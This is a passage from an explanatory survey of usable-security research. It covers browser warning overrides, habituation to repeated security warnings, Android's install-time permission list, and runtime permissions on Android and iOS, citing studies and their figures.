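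It is harder to say whether this made people safer, because Felt and colleagues couldn't tell attacks from false alarms. Chrome recorded about 20 million warnings in the first month or so, so a rise of 25 percentage points means about 5 million more abandoned visits. If one warning in 10,000 were real, about 500 of those visits would have led to an attack and the rest would have been harmless. Some people may not have realized they could continue. Google monitored its help forum for complaints about this and found none, but it could easily have missed people who gave up or switched browsers.

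Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users what they had based their decision on, just after each had responded to a real warning. Users gave many reasons, which varied with the situation. Unlike earlier researchers, Reeder and colleagues found no single dominant cause of bad decisions, such as habituation, and they expected further progress to come from clearing up many smaller misunderstandings. Habit may have played a larger part than the answers suggest, since many of these decisions take only a couple of seconds, but the answers are evidence that not every override is a reflex.

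### How long an override should last

Browser makers also have to decide whether to repeat a warning when someone returns to a site after overriding it. Repeating it every time teaches the owner of an old printer that triggers certificate warnings to dismiss them, but never repeating it can leave a person exposed to an attacker indefinitely after one mistake. In early 2016, eight major browsers had four different policies, several of which were probably chosen because they were easy to program. Chrome's original policy, which was to discard the override when the browser closed, was certainly chosen for that reason.

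Weinberger and Felt tested six policies for how long an override lasts on randomly chosen Chrome users. They waited three months so that the longest overrides could begin to expire, then recorded 1,614,542 warnings over 28 days. They also measured a regret rate, which is how often people who had overridden a warning turned back when they saw it again.

| Chrome remembered an override for | Turned back | Regret rate |
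|---|---:|---:|
| Until the browser closed | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Weinberger and Felt were willing to accept a rise in regret of up to five percentage points, and a week was the longest period that met this limit. Chrome adopted the one-week period in September 2015. The limit was a judgement, as the researchers acknowledge, and a company more worried about false alarms could reasonably have chosen three months.

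The improvement in the middle column comes partly from counting fewer repeat overrides. Akhawe and Felt had imagined a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. If the browser warns every time, the user overrides nine warnings in ten, or 90%, but if it remembers the first override, the same behavior produces one override in two warnings, or 50%. The trial therefore shows that remembering overrides for longer spares people many warnings they would have overridden anyway, but not that people became more cautious. The same effect probably explains some of the gap between Chrome and Firefox in 2013, because Firefox remembered overrides permanently by default. Regret is an imperfect measure too, since someone may turn back the second time only because they are busy.

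Chrome remembers an override of a certificate warning for a week, but only for one site and one certificate, so an attacker who presents a different certificate triggers a new warning. Chrome also drops the override if the site later presents a valid certificate or the user clears the browsing history. Hardly anyone knew about this policy. When Google surveyed people in Australia and the United States, about half said they had no idea how long Chrome would remember their choice, and just over half wanted it to remember only while they were using the site.

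### Removing false alarms at the source

Even if a browser improves its warning pages and remembers users' decisions for longer, users still have to deal with other people's mistakes. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark, Felt and colleagues (2017) investigated the causes of a sample of more than 300 million Chrome certificate errors. More than half came from the user's computer or network rather than the site. Chrome can now recognize several of these faults and tell the user how to fix them. For example, it asks the user to correct a wrong clock, and it offers to open the log-in page if a hotel's Wi-Fi requires a log-in.

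A wrong clock is especially troublesome on sites that use HSTS, a setting that makes browsers reject any faulty certificate, because users can't click past the warning. According to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*, Google attributed 20% of HSTS errors to wrong clocks. Used properly, HSTS takes the decision away from people where a mistake would do the most harm, on sites such as banks and email services, and gives site owners a strong reason to keep their certificates valid.

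Browser makers have also made certificates easier to maintain. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, helped to found Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that has issued free certificates automatically since 2015. In April 2025 browser makers and certificate authorities agreed to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 200 days from March 2026, and to 47 days by 2029. Few site owners will want to renew by hand that often, so most will automate renewal. Until they do, they will have more chances to let a certificate expire by mistake.

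### Chrome and Firefox in 2025 and 2026

Chrome and Firefox still use full-page warnings that show the safe choice prominently and hide the override behind an "Advanced" button. They still differ in how long they keep an override. Chrome keeps it for a week, while Firefox keeps it until the user removes it, except in private windows. Both still use Google's Safe Browsing to detect malware and phishing sites. Since 2024, Chrome has by default checked addresses against Google's current list as pages load, because many malicious sites exist for only a few minutes.

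The larger change concerns sites with no encryption. For most of the web's history, browsers opened them without a warning, even though an eavesdropper can read them more easily than a site with an expired certificate. Since March 2025, Firefox has tried an encrypted connection first and, if that fails, opened the site unencrypted without a warning. Google announced in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would instead ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without encryption. Chrome wouldn't keep asking about sites the user visits regularly. In Google's trials, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

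## Experiments on how repetition weakens warnings

People who see the same warning many times tend to look at it less closely and heed it less often, an effect called habituation. Records of real clicks, such as Google's data on certificate warnings, can't show how much habituation matters, because a quick click may have other causes. Experimenters have therefore repeated warnings under controlled conditions while scanning people's brains, tracking their eyes or planting risky requests among harmless ones. In one three-week experiment, people at first refused 87% of risky requests. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%.

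### Four reasons for a quick "yes"

According to the usual theory, a person who sees a warning forms a memory of it, and the brain automatically compares later warnings with that memory. If they match, the person pays less attention, which is called habituation. If the warning doesn't appear for a while, the memory fades and some of the attention returns, which psychologists call recovery. A warning with a new appearance doesn't match the memory, so it attracts attention again. Habituation is different from a habit, which is a learned action such as moving the mouse straight to "Allow", although the two often occur together.

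Someone may also approve a request quickly because they don't understand it, because they have learned that the warning is usually false, or because they are busy. An experimenter can tell these causes apart by looking at when people start to make mistakes and what makes them stop.

| Cause of a quick "yes" | When it appears | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | After repetition, even in people who know what the warning means | A rest from the warning, or a change in its appearance |
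| Not understanding | From the first warning | Clearer wording, or training |
| Having learned that the warning is usually false | After several harmless outcomes | Fewer false alarms |
| Being busy | Whenever a warning interrupts a task, even the first time | Showing it between tasks |

Few early experiments made these comparisons. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven earlier studies, and in seven of them the researchers only inferred habituation from what people did or said. In one of these seven, by Krol and colleagues (2012), 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. That exposure might have dulled their attention, or it might equally have taught them that downloads rarely do harm. The right remedy depends on which it was, because changing a warning's colour may regain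 the attention of someone who has stopped looking but won't persuade someone who read the warning and had good reason to think it false.

### Brain scans and eye tracking

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured people's responses to repeated warnings using functional MRI, which tracks the increased blood flow to active parts of the brain. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling with further viewings. The drop was much smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance from one viewing to the next. A separate mouse-tracking experiment also suggested that responses to polymorphic warnings weaken less with repetition.

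Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, scanned the brains of 25 people and tested twelve variations in how a warning looked. Four held attention better than the rest: adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle, and making it grow as it appeared.

Each of these experiments took a single session, so none could show whether attention recovered overnight. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people's brains at the same time of day on five consecutive days, while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, for three seconds at a time, and rated how severe they were. Half of the warnings never changed. The other half appeared once a day in each of the four altered forms. Between warnings, participants saw screenshots of ordinary software, including 20 new ones every day. Tired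 participants would respond less to new pictures as well, so the new screenshots helped separate habituation from fatigue.

The eye tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses when the eye rests on one point. Participants made an average of 9.1 fixations per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of 19%. Fixations fell faster within each day than this suggests, because some attention returned overnight. The fitted trend implies that participants lost about 0.76 of a fixation between the first and fourth viewing in a day and regained 0.37, roughly half, by the next day. The scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no detectable recovery on the fifth.

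Changing the warnings slowed the decline in attention but didn't stop it. Fixations on changing warnings fell more slowly than fixations on unchanged ones, by about a third within a day and about a fifth over the week. Attention to the changing warnings recovered no better overnight than attention to the unchanged ones.

A weaker brain response to a repeated warning in a scanner may be harmless. The brain responds less to any familiar picture, and someone who recognizes a warning at a glance may still make the right choice. The participants also had nothing at stake.

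### Three weeks of warnings on phones

To test whether habituation changes behavior, Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. The students believed they were rating apps from a store unconnected to the researchers, who actually ran it. Each weekday for three weeks, they chose three of ten little-known apps to install. Before each installation, the store showed a warning listing the permissions the app requested.

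The students were told to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They first had to pass a quiz on this list, and they were told that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The warning always looked the same for 55 students. The other 47 saw 16 versions of it, half of them animated, in sets of four that changed every four days.

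| Appearance of the warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Participants saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, so this decline didn't require a flood of them. It came in very small steps. Let the odds of refusal be the number of risky apps that people refuse for each one they install. For the unchanging warning, the researchers' statistical model implies that after n warnings

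odds of refusal ≈ 8 × 0.973ⁿ

A typical participant saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, which brings the odds of refusing a risky app down from 8:1 to about 1.2:1. At those odds, people refuse 54% of risky apps, close to what the researchers observed. Each warning lowers the odds by less than 3%, so people would hardly notice the change in themselves. Changing warnings lowered the odds by about 1.2% each.

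Misunderstanding can't easily explain the decline, because everyone had passed the quiz. The odds of refusal roughly doubled after at least a day without warnings, as we would expect from habituation, although the estimate is imprecise. False alarms are a more serious rival explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have concluded that it was safe. Vance and colleagues answer that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the group with changing warnings did better. This is a good argument that false alarms don't explain the final gap of 21 percentage points between the groups, but it doesn't explain why refusals fell by 11 points even among people with changing warnings. Some of them may have learned that the apps were harmless, or grown bored with the daily task.

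The starting rate of 87% is probably higher than it would be in everyday life. These students knew which permissions to look for, and more than a third of the warnings contained one. Phone users don't have a list of permissions to look for, and really dangerous requests are much rarer. The decline is therefore a better guide to ordinary behaviour than the starting rate.

### Warnings that look like ordinary notifications

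Habituation to one message can also weaken people's response to another that looks similar, an effect psychologists call generalization. People could therefore be habituated to a security warning they have never seen.

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) report signs of habituation from a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Each user saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. So did polite requests, although research in social psychology had suggested they would have the opposite effect. Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that people are used to having to accept licence agreements before they can use a program, and so blindly accept other dialogs that resemble them.

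The experiment was large and its users were making real decisions, but its evidence for habituation is indirect. The researchers didn't control how many licence agreements each user had seen before, and a label that presents consent as voluntary may make people less likely to consent simply by telling them they can refuse.

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) controlled how many routine notifications people dismissed before seeing a security warning. They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, on what appeared to be real websites. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a small box showing their score. Half saw a single security warning after the first picture, before any score box had appeared. The other half saw it after the fifteenth picture, after dismissing 14 score boxes. Everyone used their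 own computer, and many said afterwards that they had believed the warning was real.

Two of the warnings, a website's request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension, looked much like the score box. The percentages below are approximate conversions of the published odds.

| Warning | Looked like the score box | Approved when it came first | Approved after 14 score boxes |
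|---|---|---:|---:|
| Request for location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Request to install an extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Request to save a program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Request to open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

Each percentage is a rough estimate because it comes from about 60 people. The increase for location requests is fairly convincing. The increase for extensions is only just statistically significant in the researchers' one-sided test, which assumed in advance that approvals could only rise.

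To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a warning. They reacted to the duck about as quickly after 14 score boxes as at the start. If the participants had merely grown tired or careless, their response to the duck should have changed too.

Other results fit the theory less well. People also answered the request to save a program about half a second faster after seeing the score boxes, even though the request looked quite different from them. Vance and colleagues treat this as no difference, although it was statistically significant by the usual standard. They acknowledge that participants may have learned where to click. This would have a similar effect to habituation in the look-alike warnings, because people who know where the button is can click it before they have read the text.

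A later study with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), supports the basic finding with two field experiments and one brain-scanning experiment. It concludes that habituation can spread from notifications to warnings even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The problem was smaller when warnings either looked different or required a different response. The standard advice to make all of a program's dialogs look alike therefore appears to be wrong for security warnings.

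### Warnings that come at a bad moment

People may ignore even a warning they have never seen before because they are busy with something else. The first experiment in *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 24 people in a scanner. Participants learned which permissions were malicious and repeated a quiz until they made no mistakes. They then responded to a series of permission warnings while holding a seven-digit code in memory, just after recalling the code, or with no code to remember.

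Participants knew the right answers, but they made the wrong choice on 22.9% of warnings that appeared while they were remembering a code, compared with 8.8% of warnings that came just after the memory task and 7.4% of those with no code. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region needed for recalling facts, was lower when the warning interrupted the memory task. Participants whose activity dropped most also tended to lose the most accuracy.

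Jenkins and colleagues then worked with Google engineers on a more realistic online test of 856 people. Participants watched a short video, described it on another site and copied a confirmation code to get paid. At one of nine points in this process, a message from Chrome offered to remove unwanted software from their computer.

| When the message appeared | People who ignored it |
|---|---:|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
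| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| On moving to the second site | 46% |
| On the way to closing the page | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

Each participant saw the message only once, and the researchers chose the moment at random, so habituation can't explain these differences. The results fit the browser survey by Reeder and colleagues, who found no single dominant cause of bad decisions about warnings. But "ignored" here means clicking neither button. The researchers counted clicking "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message after deciding that it was itself malicious. The table therefore shows when people respond to a message, but gives little evidence of whether they choose well.

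Better timing adds almost no burden for users, but it only works for messages that can wait. A browser can wait until a video ends before offering to clean up the computer, whereas it has to show a certificate warning immediately because the user is already trying to open the site.

Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and Kirwan worked together on the five-day scans, the phone experiment, the Batman experiment and this one. The experiments use different methods and their results broadly agree, but they do not independently confirm one another.

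### How well the remedies last

Changing a warning's appearance is the remedy that has been tested over the longest period. At the end of the three-week phone experiment, people refused 76% of risky apps if the warning's appearance changed, compared with 55% if it stayed the same. The changes take users little extra time, since one click still answers the warning, although an animation can briefly delay reading. But refusals fell by 11 percentage points over the three weeks even with changing warnings, and at that rate they would have reached 55% after about nine weeks. A warning with no fixed appearance may also be easier to fake, because users no longer know what the real one looks like.

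Another approach is to make people deal with the important text before they can continue. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several designs, called attractors. Some only highlighted the text, while others temporarily blocked the risky option. In two experiments, participants visited a site that seemed to require a browser plug-in and saw a realistic installation dialog with clues that the software might be harmful. They were less likely to overlook these clues when the design temporarily blocked them from installing.

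In a third experiment, participants answered the same dialog repeatedly until the researchers changed a piece of text that had never mattered before. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. People were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision with the designs that blocked the risky option as with an ordinary dialog.

Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times, so it couldn't show how much of the inattention came from repetition. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with four amounts of exposure. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. With two designs that made people interact with the text, more repetition caused no significant decline. This is the best sign so far that a design can resist habituation instead of just slowing it. But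 the test took place in a single online session, and over several weeks people might learn to perform the extra step without reading the text.

The extra step also takes time on every harmless request. Suppose it adds five seconds and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Users would then spend about 83 minutes on the extra step for each harmful request. That could be worthwhile for installing software, which people do rarely and which can cause serious damage, but it would be hard to justify for a dialog that appears dozens of times a day.

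Some people read a dialog and give whatever answer lets them continue. *Improving Security Decisions with Polymorphic and Audited Dialogs* (Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, 2007) describes audited dialogs designed for this problem. The researchers' email program asked users about the context of an attachment before opening it and used their answers to recommend what to do. One version changed the form of the dialog and delayed the user's response. Another also told users that it would forward their answers to auditors, who could suspend anyone who gave unjustified ones.

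In laboratory tests, people took fewer unjustified risks with the changing dialogs than with conventional ones, and fewer still when auditors might check their answers. Neither version made them significantly less willing to open attachments when doing so was justified. The tests were too short to show whether the effect would survive months in which no auditor objected. Auditing also takes other people's time and requires someone with authority over the user, so it suits an employer far better than a household.

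## Android permissions shown before installation

Until 2015, Android phones asked people to approve an app's access before installing it. The developer declared which permissions the app needed, the phone listed them, and the user had to accept the whole list or go without the app. In 2011, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that about one person in six looked at the list when installing an app, and that few understood it well.

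### How the list worked

Android runs each app in a sandbox where, by default, the app can open only its own files. The app needs a permission to use most sensitive resources, such as the camera or the call log. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions in three levels, according to *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011). With a normal permission, an app could annoy the user but not harm them, for example by changing the wallpaper. With a dangerous permission, it could cost the user money or expose private information. The most powerful permissions went almost exclusively to apps that came with the phone.

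Suppose someone wants a torch app, which uses the camera's flash as a light. The developer has listed the app's permissions in a file packaged with it. When the user presses "Download" in the Android Market, Google's app store at the time, a final page shows the permissions as small labels under large category headings.

| Label on the list | What it allows | Why a torch app might ask |
|---|---|---|
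| Take pictures | Taking photos and video at any time | It controls the flash through the camera |
| Full Internet access | Sending and receiving data | It shows advertisements |
| Fine (GPS) location | Finding the phone's exact position | Advertisers may want it |
| Read contact data | Reading the address book | No obvious reason |

A user who objects to the last permission on the list can't refuse just that one. If they accept the list, the app can read the address book that evening or a year later without asking again.

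The list's one real strength was that Android enforced it. An app that hadn't declared access to contacts couldn't read them unless it exploited a flaw in Android, whereas a licence agreement relies on the company to keep to it. Google asked only once because it feared that frequent prompts would teach users to say "OK" to everything.

But the list showed only what an app could reach, not what it did with the data. Brightest Flashlight Free, a torch app with tens of millions of downloads, sent users' precise location to advertising networks, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Goldenshores Technologies, LLC* (2014). The app's permission list mentioned location, as the legal blog Inside Privacy pointed out, but didn't show whether the app shared it. The app also sent users' location before they had accepted or refused its licence agreement. The FTC announced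 a settlement in which the company agreed to explain when, how and why it collected location data, and to get express consent first.

### Who looked at the list

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports two studies, run partly to check one against the other. In September 2011 the researchers advertised a survey inside Android apps in the United States and Canada, offering a free music download, and got 308 valid responses. When asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% of respondents included permissions in their answer and 71% included reviews.

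People may misremember or exaggerate their caution, so the researchers also watched 25 Android users from the San Francisco area install apps on their own phones. The researchers met participants in a coffee shop and introduced themselves as computer science students, without mentioning security. The main task was to find an app for shopping coupons. Once a participant had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

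Of the 24 laboratory participants counted, four (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten hadn't looked but knew that the page listed them, and the other ten (42%) didn't know the list existed. The close match between the two studies is partly luck, because with so few participants the true laboratory figure could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. Both studies still indicate that only a small minority of users look at the permissions.

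Three of the ten who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, and one woman had gradually stopped worrying about the location permission because so many apps requested it. Two of those who had never noticed the permissions mistook the page for legal terms. This fits Böhme and Köpsell's suggestion that people had learned from licence agreements to accept similar-looking dialogs without reading them.

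By contrast, Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012) reported in *A Conundrum of Permissions*, based on 20 interviews, that people generally did view and read the permission screens but didn't understand them. Interviews are a poor way to establish how often people look during an ordinary installation, so the Berkeley figures are probably the better guide. Kelley and colleagues also found that people believed app stores tested apps and rejected bad ones, a belief that makes skipping the list quite reasonable. According to Felt, Ha and colleagues, Google did not review Android apps at the time.

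### What people understood

The survey by Felt, Ha and colleagues included three questions drawn at random from a set of eleven. Each question showed a permission as it appeared on the phone and asked what it would let an app do. Of the 302 people who answered all three, eight (3%) got them all right.

That figure understates what people knew. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right choice and no wrong one. By that standard, 21% of answers were correct, but 53% included at least one right choice. Someone who could answer 70% of such questions would get three in a row only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Even the researchers had misunderstood one permission, and discovered only later that any app could view and edit the phone's photos without any permission.

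In *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, Benton, Camp and Garg (2013) reported much higher scores on their own quiz. Their 185 participants answered 58% of questions correctly. For "Read phone state and identity", the figure was 49%, compared with 5% in the Berkeley survey. But these participants had already seen plain explanations of permissions during the study, so ordinary users would probably score lower.

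People often misunderstood permissions because they relied on the large headings. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls. Access to contacts appeared under "Personal Information", and one participant in the laboratory study believed it let an app read all the data on her phone.

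Participants also couldn't tell what an app was unable to do. The researchers asked each one whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Eleven wrongly thought the app could, including a man with some experience writing Android apps. He didn't know whether sending texts required its own permission, and he would have had to know which other permissions existed to be sure the app couldn't do it.

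### Did the list change what people installed?

In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had at some point decided against installing an app because of its permissions. That figure is probably too high, because they had just taken a quiz about permissions. In the laboratory study, five of the 25 participants (20%) could describe such a case when the researchers asked for details. One had turned down a social networking app because they feared it would post their exact location.

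Five of the 25 participants (20%) paid at least occasional attention to permissions and could describe them reasonably well. Five had cancelled an installation, but only two people were in both groups. Two of the others who had cancelled understood very little of what they read, though a badly informed refusal can still keep out a bad app.

Felt, Ha and colleagues suggested that a careful minority of users might protect everyone else by warning them. All but three participants read reviews while choosing an app, and six said they had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. The idea is plausible, but reviewers could see only what an app requested, and couldn't find out where it sent the data without special tools. Brightest Flashlight was still among the top free apps in May 2013, although its public permission list included location.

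The experiment by Benton and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. Participants chose from nine invented apps in a simulated store. Two were weather apps with the same description, but one also wanted access to text messages, contacts, phone calls and stored files. Neither this extra access nor a further screen explaining the permissions in plain words made a significant difference to how many people rejected it. Popularity had a clearer effect. People were significantly more likely to reject three of the nine apps as unpopular when the store showed fewer than 100 downloads instead of more than 500,000. Participants may have been careless about permissions because their own phones were not at risk, but they still checked the download counts.

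In a second experiment, the researchers added cartoon eyes to the permission page as a warning. People rejected more apps because of permissions when every app had the eyes than when none did. Showing the eyes only on risky apps didn't increase these rejections, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Why developers asked for too much

An enforced list protects people only if developers keep it short. Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to check whether they did. It identified the Android functions used in an app's code and worked out which permissions those functions required. Any other permission on the app's list was unnecessary. Google's documentation gave the requirements for only 78 functions, so the researchers tested Android itself and found 1,259 that needed a permission.

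About a third of 940 Android apps requested more permissions than they used. Among those that the tool Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. The researchers checked 40 apps by hand and found that 39 of Stowaway's 42 warnings were correct.

The small excess suggests confusion more than greed. An app doesn't need the camera permission to take a picture through the phone's own camera app, which already has it. Yet 81% of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily took pictures this way. Other developers mixed up permissions with similar names, copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing.

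Developers also had an incentive to request permissions before they needed them. Android installed updates automatically unless the new version requested more permissions, in which case the user had to approve the update. A developer who might want location access next year could avoid that approval step by requesting it now. Felt, Chin and colleagues thought some developers might be doing this on purpose, but didn't measure how many.

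Stowaway can't detect an app that uses a permission for something its users don't want. A torch app that sends users' location to advertisers uses the location permission, so the tool would count the request as necessary. The share of apps with more access than their advertised purpose required was therefore probably higher than a third.

### Four faults in the design

The timing was wrong because people had to decide before they had used the app. The installation page didn't show whether an app would use their location for a map or for advertising. Developers couldn't wait to request access until the user opened a feature that needed it. According to CommonsWare's *Android 6.0's Runtime Permissions System* (2016), they had to request everything up front, which produced a "scary list".

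The choice was also all or nothing, so users had to weigh one unwanted permission against the whole value of the app. An app that needed a phone feature for a single task could get unlimited access to it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Android M and Privacy*. The obvious remedy was a switch for each permission, but Felt, Ha and colleagues advised against it until people understood permissions better, arguing that it would add complexity without adding control. They may have been too cautious, since someone who knows only that a torch app has no use for an address book can sensibly turn off its access to contacts.

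The permission labels were too technical. They named a resource, such as "phone state", and users had to work out the danger themselves. Felt, Ha and colleagues wanted labels to describe risks instead, and suggested replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". Their example shows how hard this is, because it leaves out the more serious risk that an app will send private data to someone else.

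Finally, permissions never expired, and users could revoke them only by uninstalling the app. Someone who installed a torch app during a power cut in January could still be sharing their location with it in December. An update could also use an existing permission for a new purpose without the user's approval, which was required only for additional permissions.

### How Google retired the list

Google announced the switch to runtime permissions in August 2015, but it applied only to apps built for the new version, Android 6.0. Every Android app declares a target version, the release its developer designed it for. If an app declared an older version, the phone still showed the old permission list before installation, although people with Android 6.0 could withdraw dangerous permissions afterwards.

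Spyware makers took advantage of this. In 2019, Google reported that over 95% of the spyware it detected outside its own store deliberately targeted older versions of Android to avoid runtime permissions. This is indirect but quite strong evidence about the list, because the people with most to gain from users' consent preferred to ask for it at installation.

Google closed the gap slowly. Under a policy announced in 2017, its store began requiring new apps to target a recent version of Android in August 2018 and extended the rule to updates that November. Phones could still install older apps from other sources until 2023, when Android 14 blocked the installation of apps built for versions before 6.0, as Google's *Behavior changes* explains. Old apps already on a phone stayed there after the upgrade.

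Android still grants normal permissions at installation. These include internet access, vibration and launching when the phone starts, according to Google's 2016 developer documentation, *Many permissions are designated as PROTECTION_NORMAL*. Users get no prompt for these and can't withdraw them. Android also grants signature permissions at installation, but only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app or system that defines the permission.

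Google has moved some access out of this group as its risks became clearer. The internet permission used to let any app contact other devices on the same local network, such as printers and televisions. Apps could use what they found to identify users or infer their location. Google's *Local network permission* describes a new runtime permission for this access. It became mandatory with Android 17 in June 2026, but once again, apps that target older versions keep their access without asking.

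## Runtime permissions on Android and iOS

Android and iPhone apps now request access to sensitive data, such as the user's location or contacts, while they are running, usually the first time they need it. People can refuse one request and still use the rest of the app. In two studies, people using their own Android phones refused about one request in six. But one answer normally covers all the app's later uses of the same data, and people may want to allow access in one situation and refuse it in another.

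### From one decision to several

Apple introduced these prompts first. iPhones already asked before sharing a user's location, and iOS 6 extended the prompts to contacts, calendars and photos in 2012. Android 6.0 followed in 2015, so users no longer had to give a torch app access to their contacts in order to install it. Apple and Google have since added narrower options to address problems that first-use prompts don't solve.

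| Change | iPhone | Android | Fault it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts at first use | 2012 for most personal data | 2015 | People had to accept every permission before trying the app |
| Access only while the app is in use | 2014 | 2019 | Apps could follow people in the background |
| One-time access | 2019 | 2020 | Permission outlasted the task |
| Approximate location | 2020 | 2021 | Apps got more detail than they needed |
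| Automatic removal from unused apps | Reminders about background location, 2019 | 2020 | Permissions never expired |

A map app with location access only while in use can follow a drive without recording where the user sleeps. One-time access ends soon after the user leaves the app. This suits a parking app needed for a single visit to a town, but an app opened every day will prompt the user repeatedly.

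Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, recorded the permission decisions of 1,719 people on their own phones. About 11% of them had Android 10, the first version that let users limit location access to when an app was in use, and they chose this option for two thirds of the location requests they allowed. For 24% of all approvals, participants said they would have preferred to give permission only temporarily.

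Android and iOS let users give an app their approximate location, which shows only their general area, instead of their precise location. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, tested whether people use this choice sensibly by showing 2,579 American Android users location prompts for three imaginary apps. Among those who allowed access, 91% chose precise location for a ride-sharing app and 71% chose approximate location for a local news app. These prompts had no preselected answer. Real phones default to precise location, and iPhones put the alternative in a small switch in the corner of the map, so fewer people probably choose approximate location in practice.

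Automatic removal helps people who never review their permissions. Android withdraws the runtime permissions of an app that the user hasn't opened for a few months, and the app has to ask for them again. This stops a forgotten torch app from reading the user's location, but not one they still open every week.

Android and iOS still relied on first-use prompts in 2026, while extending them to more kinds of access. Android's new local network permission, for example, matches one that iPhones have had since 2020. Both systems also have pickers that let people share a single photo with an app without giving it access to the whole collection.

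### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why a single yes-or-no permission is often too crude. Under this theory, a flow of data is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on the situation, who receives the data and what kind of data it is. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but would object if the doctor sent them to the patient's employer.

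People may be happy for a weather app to use their location for a forecast, but not to pass it to advertisers. A phone permission can't express this difference because it specifies the app and the type of data, but not what the app will use the data for or who will eventually receive it.

Norms are hard to measure, so in *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) asked people what they expected and what they would have blocked. Expectations are an imperfect substitute for norms, because someone who has learned that free games collect their location will expect it and may still think it wrong. What people would block is more useful, although it also reflects personal preference.

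### How often apps used protected data

The researchers gave 36 people modified Android phones to use in place of their own for a week. The recruitment advertisement didn't mention privacy. The phones recorded each time an app used something that Android protects with a permission, and occasionally took a screenshot of what the user was doing at the time.

Apps made 27 million such requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. For 75% of them, the user had no sign that the app was running, and for 60% the screen was off. Many were harmless. Facebook's app, for example, checked for a network connection almost five times a second at its busiest.

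More worryingly, apps accessed location, text messages and browsing history 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds, and 77% of the time they did so out of the user's sight. Android displayed an icon when an app used GPS, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests because apps usually got the phone's location in other ways, such as from nearby Wi-Fi networks or a position Android had already stored.

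At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots and said whether they would have blocked the app from getting the data. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see or otherwise notice, and 43% of requests from apps they couldn't. They thought the app didn't need the data in about half of the requests they would have blocked, and considered the data too private in about a third.

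Participants judged these requests afterwards, and they didn't lose a feature they wanted by saying "block". They also knew little about what the apps had been doing. Before revealing the type of access each request involved, the researchers asked participants to pick it from five options. For the requests they wanted to block, participants picked correctly 24% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

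### Why the first answer can be wrong

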